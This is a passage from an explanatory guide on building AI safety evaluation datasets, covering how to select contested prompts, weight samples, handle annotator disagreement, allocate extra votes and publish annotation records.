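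Weighting makes the estimate a little less precise, because each harmful answer to a unanimous prompt counts as ten. The standard error here is about 2.7 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for a simple random sample of 180 prompts. But the builder gets 90 split prompts to study, whereas a random sample would contain about 18.

The method fails if some items had no chance of selection. Suppose the builder instead takes the most divided prompts first and stops at 100. The set contains every split prompt and no unanimous ones. The chatbot gives harmful answers to 40 of the 100, but it was never tested on the other 900. The rate for the whole pool could be anything from 4% to 94%, and weighting cannot narrow that range because the untested prompts have no results to weight.

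DIVE has this problem because its greedy selection gave some pairs no chance of being selected in topics with many split votes. The overall shares selected, such as 21% of the pairs with no "unsafe" votes, therefore can't be used as inclusion probabilities. A researcher who weighted the data by them would be using images on scarce topics to represent images on common ones.

Weighting the selected prompts also only gives estimates for the pool they came from, which may not resemble ordinary use. DIVE's pool came from an adversarial contest, so even a perfect estimate of the pool's rate of harm would be far too high for ordinary users.

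### What a selected set is good for

Many questions, such as whether two groups judge the same items differently, don't require a rate for the pool. In DIVE, each of the 30 demographic groups rated an average of 936 of the 1,000 pairs, so a difference between groups can't be due to one group seeing much worse images. The size of the difference still depends on which images are in the set. A gap in how groups judge stereotypes might almost vanish in a set made up mostly of landscapes.

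Such comparisons are safest between groups that had no part in the selection. If the original voters had all been young men, the rule would have picked images that divide young men and missed many that divide older women. Rastogi and colleagues have no demographic information about the policy annotators, so they can't check for this.

A selected set also supplies many examples of why people object, and does so faster than a random sample would. One woman commented on an image of a secretary that secretaries do not have to be women, and another wrote that a picture showed Argentinians living a stereotypically poor life. In the 2024 paper, Rastogi and colleagues had a language model summarise comments by White, Black and East Asian women. The groups raised similar concerns, but White women more often wrote about how other people might react. The word "people" made up 1.1% of the words in their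 comments, compared with 0.7% for Black and East Asian women. These figures describe only annotators who chose to comment, and annotators left comments with 8.4% of their ratings.

Builders can also use the set to test a safety policy. The policy annotators and both classifiers called the same 307 of DIVE's 450 bias pairs safe. A policy writer could read the ones that the public found harmful and decide for each whether the rules should cover it. Some will turn out to be rating mistakes, which take a minute each to review. It doesn't matter for this purpose how common such pairs are, because a single pair that the rules fail to cover shows that they need an addition.

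## How can a dataset keep contested items and leave out noise?

When annotators disagree about a prompt, the dataset's builder can keep it with all its votes, clarify the instructions until annotators agree, or remove it. Each policy suits a different purpose, and a builder can use different policies for different prompts. All three require knowing which prompts are contested, which a builder can't tell from a handful of old votes.

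### Keep, clarify or remove?

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call the first policy descriptive annotation. Annotators give their own opinions, and the dataset works like a survey. Its main advantage is that it can show who objects to what. For example, Röttger and colleagues cite research showing that non-Black annotators are more likely to rate African American English as toxic, a pattern that merged labels would hide. But a survey needs many people from the population it represents. One study the paper mentions used 641 annotators for 15 texts.

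Under the second policy, called prescriptive annotation, annotators apply a written rule whether or not they agree with it, so any disagreement points to an annotator's mistake or a gap in the rule. This suits a company that needs its filter to enforce one content policy, and it puts that policy in writing, where people can challenge it.

To compare the two, the researchers had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts:

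| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Detailed guidelines cut disagreement from about 27% to 6%, while a short definition made no clear difference. The detailed guidelines told annotators to set their own views aside, so the drop doesn't show that they came to share one view of hate speech.

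Clarification therefore suits the question about the grandmother's bank account better than the comedy routine. A ruling on the routine would get annotators to agree, but the labels would no longer show that people dispute it.

Strict rules can also make annotators agree on something nobody wanted to measure. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, cite a study that sorted television programmes by violence. Its coders agreed well, but their rules put a show of funny home videos in the same category as a crime drama. Kraus and Kroll recommend resolving disagreement on tasks with an observable answer, such as counting words, and preserving it on tasks where people must draw on their own beliefs, such as identifying sexist language.

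The case for removing items on which annotators disagree comes from tests that allow only one right answer. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two collections in which several people had compared pairs of chatbot answers. Annotators' preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. The researchers attribute more than 75% of these disagreements to causes such as taste and vague prompts, though errors played a part in 14% and 24% of the cases they categorised.

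A judge model picked a winner about as often on pairs of answers that divided people as on pairs where people agreed. When people disagreed about whether complying with a request was better than refusing it, the model chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. A chatbot that refuses whenever some users would want it to will therefore lose points for a defensible policy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that general tests of ability should use only items with high agreement.

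They tried this on WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, by training a model to rank its prompts by how divisive the answers were. They checked the top 50 and found 21 disputes over whether to comply or refuse, and WildBench's judge had favoured compliance in all 21. The ranking method is too weak to use without such a check. On human data, given one strongly divisive pair and one with high agreement, it ranked the divisive pair higher only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

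Removing those 21 prompts makes sense in a test of general ability, but in a safety test they may be among the most useful. Removal can also change what a test covers. *TWIST* (2026), a benchmark of conversational memory, began with 200 candidate items and dropped those that failed a review of the annotators' disagreements. The number of items meant to contain a contradiction fell from 74 to 38, while the other two kinds lost only three items in total.

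A builder can avoid losing contested items by publishing two scores. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark for sending customer messages to the right department, keeps all 322 test items in its main score and gives a second score for the 313 on which two model annotators agreed. The two scores can't differ much when only nine items are in dispute, but they could in a set with many contested prompts. For those prompts, the builder could score a model against the spread of people's votes instead of a single right answer.

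### Select on one set of votes and measure on another

A dataset builder should settle the instructions before collecting the votes used to select prompts, because annotators before and after a change would be answering different questions. Kraus and Kroll suggest a small pilot to learn whether disagreements come from the task design, an unclear rule or personal judgement. They also recommend practice rounds and short sessions to reduce mistakes.

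The builder then collects the first votes, selects the prompts that split, and puts those prompts to new annotators. In the earlier pool of 10,000 prompts with a 10% slip rate, five votes per prompt selected 625 contested prompts and 729 consensus prompts. If the builder requires another 3–2 split from five new people, a consensus prompt has an 8.1% chance of passing and a contested one has a 62.5% chance:

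729 × 0.081 ≈ 59 consensus prompts

625 × 0.625 ≈ 391 contested prompts

The noise share falls from 54% to 13%. The second round costs 1,354 × 5 = 6,770 votes, on top of the 50,000 in the first, and loses 234 of the 625 contested prompts, more than a third. Other rules strike a different balance:

| Second-round rule | Extra votes | Consensus prompts kept | Contested prompts kept | Noise share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
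| No second round | 0 | 729 | 625 | 54% |
| Five votes, at least one on each side | 6,770 | 299 | 586 | 34% |
| Five votes, at least two on each side | 6,770 | 59 | 391 | 13% |
| Ten votes, at least three on each side | 13,540 | 51 | 557 | 8% |
| Ten votes, at least four on each side | 13,540 | 9 | 410 | 2% |

Collecting ten new votes and requiring at least three on each side looks like the best trade-off here, because it keeps 89% of the contested prompts and removes most of the noise. Asking ten people about every prompt from the start would take 50,000 extra votes and leave a noise share of 15%. If training halves the slip rate to 5%, the second round of five votes leaves a noise share of about 1%.

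If the builder filters prompts with the second set of votes, those votes will overstate disagreement on the prompts that remain, just as the first set did. When the rule requires two votes on each side, 450 prompts remain. Two people disagree on these prompts 60% of the time in the second set of votes, but new annotators would disagree about 46% of the time. To measure disagreement accurately, the builder can either collect a third set of votes or keep all 1,354 prompts and use the second set only for measurement.

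*TWIST* has the same problem in a set selected for agreement. Its two annotators had a reliability of 0.565 on all 200 candidates and 0.851 on the 161 kept after filtering. The paper reports both figures and explains that the second is not an independent estimate, because it partly results from the filtering. A new annotator would have to label the remaining items to get an independent estimate.

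A second round catches only mistakes that new annotators don't repeat. If 40% of annotators misread the question about the Python process, that question has about a 33% chance of passing both rounds of five votes. To catch such mistakes, the builder needs to collect annotators' reasons, as VariErr does. The second round also removes real minority objections. A prompt that one person in ten sincerely objects to has less than a 1% chance of passing both rounds. If the objectors belong to a known group, the builder can recruit enough of its members to examine their votes separately.

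### More prompts or more votes on each?

A builder with a fixed number of votes can spread them over many prompts or concentrate them on a few. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated this choice with vote patterns from real datasets. They compared an artificial model that answered like the annotators with one whose answers were partly random, and looked for the smallest number of votes at which the difference was statistically significant. With 30% noise in the worse model, they found:

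| Source of the vote patterns | Scored on majority labels | Scored on the spread of labels |
|---|---|---|
| DICES conversations | 1,000 votes, 1 per item | 500 votes, 80 per item |
| D3CODE comments | 2,500 votes, 2 per item | 1,000 votes, 140 per item |
| Kumar and colleagues' comments | 2,500 votes, 1 per item | 1,000 votes, 120 per item |

Adding more items helped most when only the majority label mattered, but a test that compared the whole spread of labels benefited from more votes per item and needed fewer votes in total.

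The right-hand column is a poor literal guide for building a dataset, since 500 votes at 80 per item cover only about six conversations. That is enough in the simulation because the worse model is equally noisy everywhere. A real chatbot may handle religion well and self-harm badly, and six conversations are too few to detect that. The best number of votes per item also depends on the statistical method. With the same vote totals, the researchers got the narrowest confidence intervals for the spread of labels from only five to seven votes per item.

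The simulation also treated every vote as coming from a different person. In practice, the same people label many items, so a strict annotator affects every item they label. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by resampling annotators as well as items. For one measure of the spread in DICES, the best number of annotators rose from 40 to 100 per conversation. When they accounted for the same people labelling whole batches of online comments, the number of votes needed to compare majority labels rose from 500 to 2,500.

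The new method also weakens the rule that majority labels need more items. In DICES, the best design for majority labels used 40 annotators per conversation and 5,000 votes, compared with one annotator and 1,000 votes in the earlier simulation.

Korn and Welty advise in *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026) that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten annotators per item, and that about 1,000 votes in total can be enough. In an earlier simulation, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), Homan, Korn and colleagues found that on one measure even a test of 1,000 items needed at least 25 annotators per item, or 25,000 votes. The total depends heavily on how much the two models being compared differ.

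These studies are about telling two models apart, which is a separate problem from finding out which prompts are contested. For the second problem, Kohli's models needed 20 to 50 training labels per item. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found little improvement beyond 20 when estimating how far annotator groups explain polarised votes. With 20 votes, the measured share for an evenly split prompt still has a standard error of 11 percentage points, down from 22 with five. Collecting 20 measuring votes on each of the 450 prompts left after the second round would take 9,000 votes.

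### Where the extra votes should go

Some prompts can get more extra votes than others. In *ActiveLab*, Goh and Mueller (2023) estimate whether relabeling an old item is better than labeling a new one. Their score is a weighted average of a classifier's confidence in the item's current label, the support from each annotator's vote, and a neutral value that matters most when votes are few. The item with the lowest score gets the next label.

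In tests on robot sensor readings with simulated annotators, allowing relabelling was never worse than always labelling new items, and it appeared vital when more than 20% of labels were wrong. Unlike contested prompts, though, each reading had one right answer.

Goh and Mueller want the method to see less value in relabelling items that many people have already split over. With only two possible labels, however, their formula can do the opposite. Suppose that all weights are equal and that annotators match the consensus 80% of the time. A prompt with one vote, and a classifier 80% sure of the same label, scores (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.8)/3 = 0.70. A prompt that has split ten people evenly, with an undecided classifier, scores

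(0.5 + 0.5 + 5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2)/12 = 0.50.

A method that gives the next vote to a prompt on which annotators are split will keep collecting votes on that prompt for as long as they disagree. A dataset builder who uses this method for safe-or-unsafe labels should therefore cap the number of votes per prompt.

Other methods assume that people can validly disagree. *ACTOR* (Wang and Plank, 2023) trained a model with a separate output for each annotator and used it to choose both the next item and the person to label it. On two hate-speech datasets, the method used about 30% of the labels and came close to the results of training on all of them. One version reached 94% of the full-training score for predicting majority labels.

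The saving doesn't necessarily apply to finding contested items. On one of the two datasets, random choice predicted where annotators disagreed slightly better than the method Wang and Plank generally recommend. The experiment also used existing labels, whereas a live project would have to keep the same annotators available. Wang and Plank leave open whether the predictions would hold for new people.

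Baumler, Sotnikova and Daumé (2023), in *Which Examples Should be Multiply Annotated?*, collect more votes on items where a model's uncertainty differs most from the annotators' disagreement. An item that splits people would get more votes if the model is confident about it, but not if the model is equally uncertain. Across several datasets, this reduced the labels needed by at least 24% on average.

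A simpler option is to collect extra votes only on items that have already caused disagreement. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) had two people and a classifier label 98 items, then followed a rule fixed in advance and sent the 15 without a unanimous label to a third person who couldn't see the earlier answers. This required 15 extra labels instead of 98, but it couldn't catch a mistake that both people and the classifier had made on the other 83. A builder can guard against that by also sending the third person a few unanimous items, chosen at random.

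*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) used models to find suspicious labels among 4,917 items on the meanings of words, and left the decisions to human experts. Human review matters because many flagged labels are correct. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged cybersecurity questions on which at least half of the models agreed on an answer that differed from the official one. An automatic check of 998 flagged questions found 238 wrong official answers and 653 correct ones. Replacing every flagged official answer with the models' answer would have introduced far more errors than it corrected.

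All of these methods collect more votes on some items than others, based on earlier votes or predictions. To compare disagreement fairly, the builder still needs a separate set of votes with the same number for every selected prompt.

### Known answers and an "unsure" option

Items with known answers catch careless annotators and provide an estimate of how often annotators choose a label by mistake. Making one item in ten a check, as ChaosNLI did, uses a tenth of the labelling budget.

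A few checks give only a rough estimate of one person's slip rate. If the builder gives each annotator 20 checks and removes anyone who gets more than five wrong, someone who slips 5% of the time will almost never fail, but someone who slips 30% of the time will pass about 42% of the time. Pooled across 50 annotators, the same checks give 1,000 answers, enough to estimate a 10% average slip rate to within about two percentage points either way. That estimate helps the builder choose a selection rule, because raising the slip rate from 5% to 10% more than doubled the share of noise in the pool in the worked example.

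Checks with known answers must use items on which nearly everyone agrees, or they will remove people for holding minority views. To catch inconsistency on harder prompts, a builder can give the same people some of those prompts again weeks later, which requires one more label each time.

Models should also be tested on items with known answers. *RefusalBench* (2026), a benchmark of biology requests, includes a separate set of requests that models should refuse. Without that set, a builder couldn't tell whether a model that answers all the borderline requests classified those requests as harmless or hardly ever refuses anything.

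An "unsure" or "borderline" option also catches forced guesses that would otherwise look like firm opinions. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), two annotators labelled 200 randomly chosen safety prompts as safe, unsafe or borderline, and disagreed on 13. The reported figures imply that eight of these disagreements were between unsafe and borderline, three between safe and borderline, and two between safe and unsafe. If borderline had not been an option, some of the milder disagreements could have been recorded as safe against unsafe.

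The extra "unsure" label requires no more votes, but annotators can use it to avoid hard decisions, and the builder has to decide in advance how to count it. "Unsure" can also mean either that the prompt lacks a fact or that the annotator can't decide even with all the facts. Separate buttons for the two meanings would help distinguish the prompt about the grandmother's bank account from the one about the comedy routine.

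### A random sample from the same pool

To check whether the selection rule worked, the builder draws a random comparison sample from the original pool, mixes it with the selected prompts, and has the same annotators label everything without knowing which prompts are which. *BioEVAL* (2026) used this kind of blinding in a review of its exam questions. It shuffled the 20 questions that were hardest for models together with 20 that every model had answered correctly, and did not show reviewers which group a question came from.

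In the worked example, two new annotators would disagree about 21% of the time on a random sample of the pool and 46% of the time on the 450 prompts that the rule kept after the second round.

The random sample also includes contested prompts that the rule missed. About 20 of 200 random prompts would be contested, and the first round would have missed seven or eight of them. Because every prompt in the pool has a known chance of selection, the builder can weight the results to estimate rates for the whole pool.

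The number of votes required depends on how small a difference the builder needs to detect. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) compared agreement on two groups of 50 items, with three annotators per item, and could detect only differences of about 15 percentage points or more. Detecting a difference of 7.5 points would take about four times as many items, or 200 in each group. At 20 votes per prompt, a random sample of 200 prompts requires 4,000 votes, less than half the number needed to measure the 450 selected prompts.

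### What to publish

A builder should publish the selection rule in enough detail for someone else to run it, including any quotas, how it breaks ties, and the number of prompts in the pool at each vote count. For each prompt, the release should give the inclusion probability, the votes used to select it and, separately, the votes used to measure it. This takes little work if the builder records everything along the way. Other researchers can then check for regression to the mean and work out how the selection affected reliability, as they could with DIVE's published vote counts.

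Freezing the list of prompts before testing any model prevents another kind of selection, in which a dataset's builders add or drop prompts after seeing how models did. *RefusalBench* froze its 141 main prompts in this way. However, any faulty prompt its builders discover later has to stay until a new version.

Individual labels matter because merged labels can hide how the builder handled disagreement. *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026) examined a multilingual benchmark in which a third review was supposed to settle disputes between two annotators. When that review didn't happen, the process kept the first annotator's label 98.7% of the time. This affected 10.6% of all prompts and 16.5% of those in Arabic, and no public description of the benchmark mentioned it. The researchers could find the problem only because the internal records still held both labels.

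Each label also needs a code for the annotator who gave it, so that other researchers can tell whether the dissenting votes came from one strict person or many different people. *Whose Gold?* (2026) couldn't use two of the four collections it examined because their builders had discarded this information. The main drawback is the risk to privacy, since an age, an ethnicity and a long record of opinions might together identify someone. Random codes and broad demographic categories reduce that risk, and the builder should ask annotators for permission to publish their votes before labelling starts.
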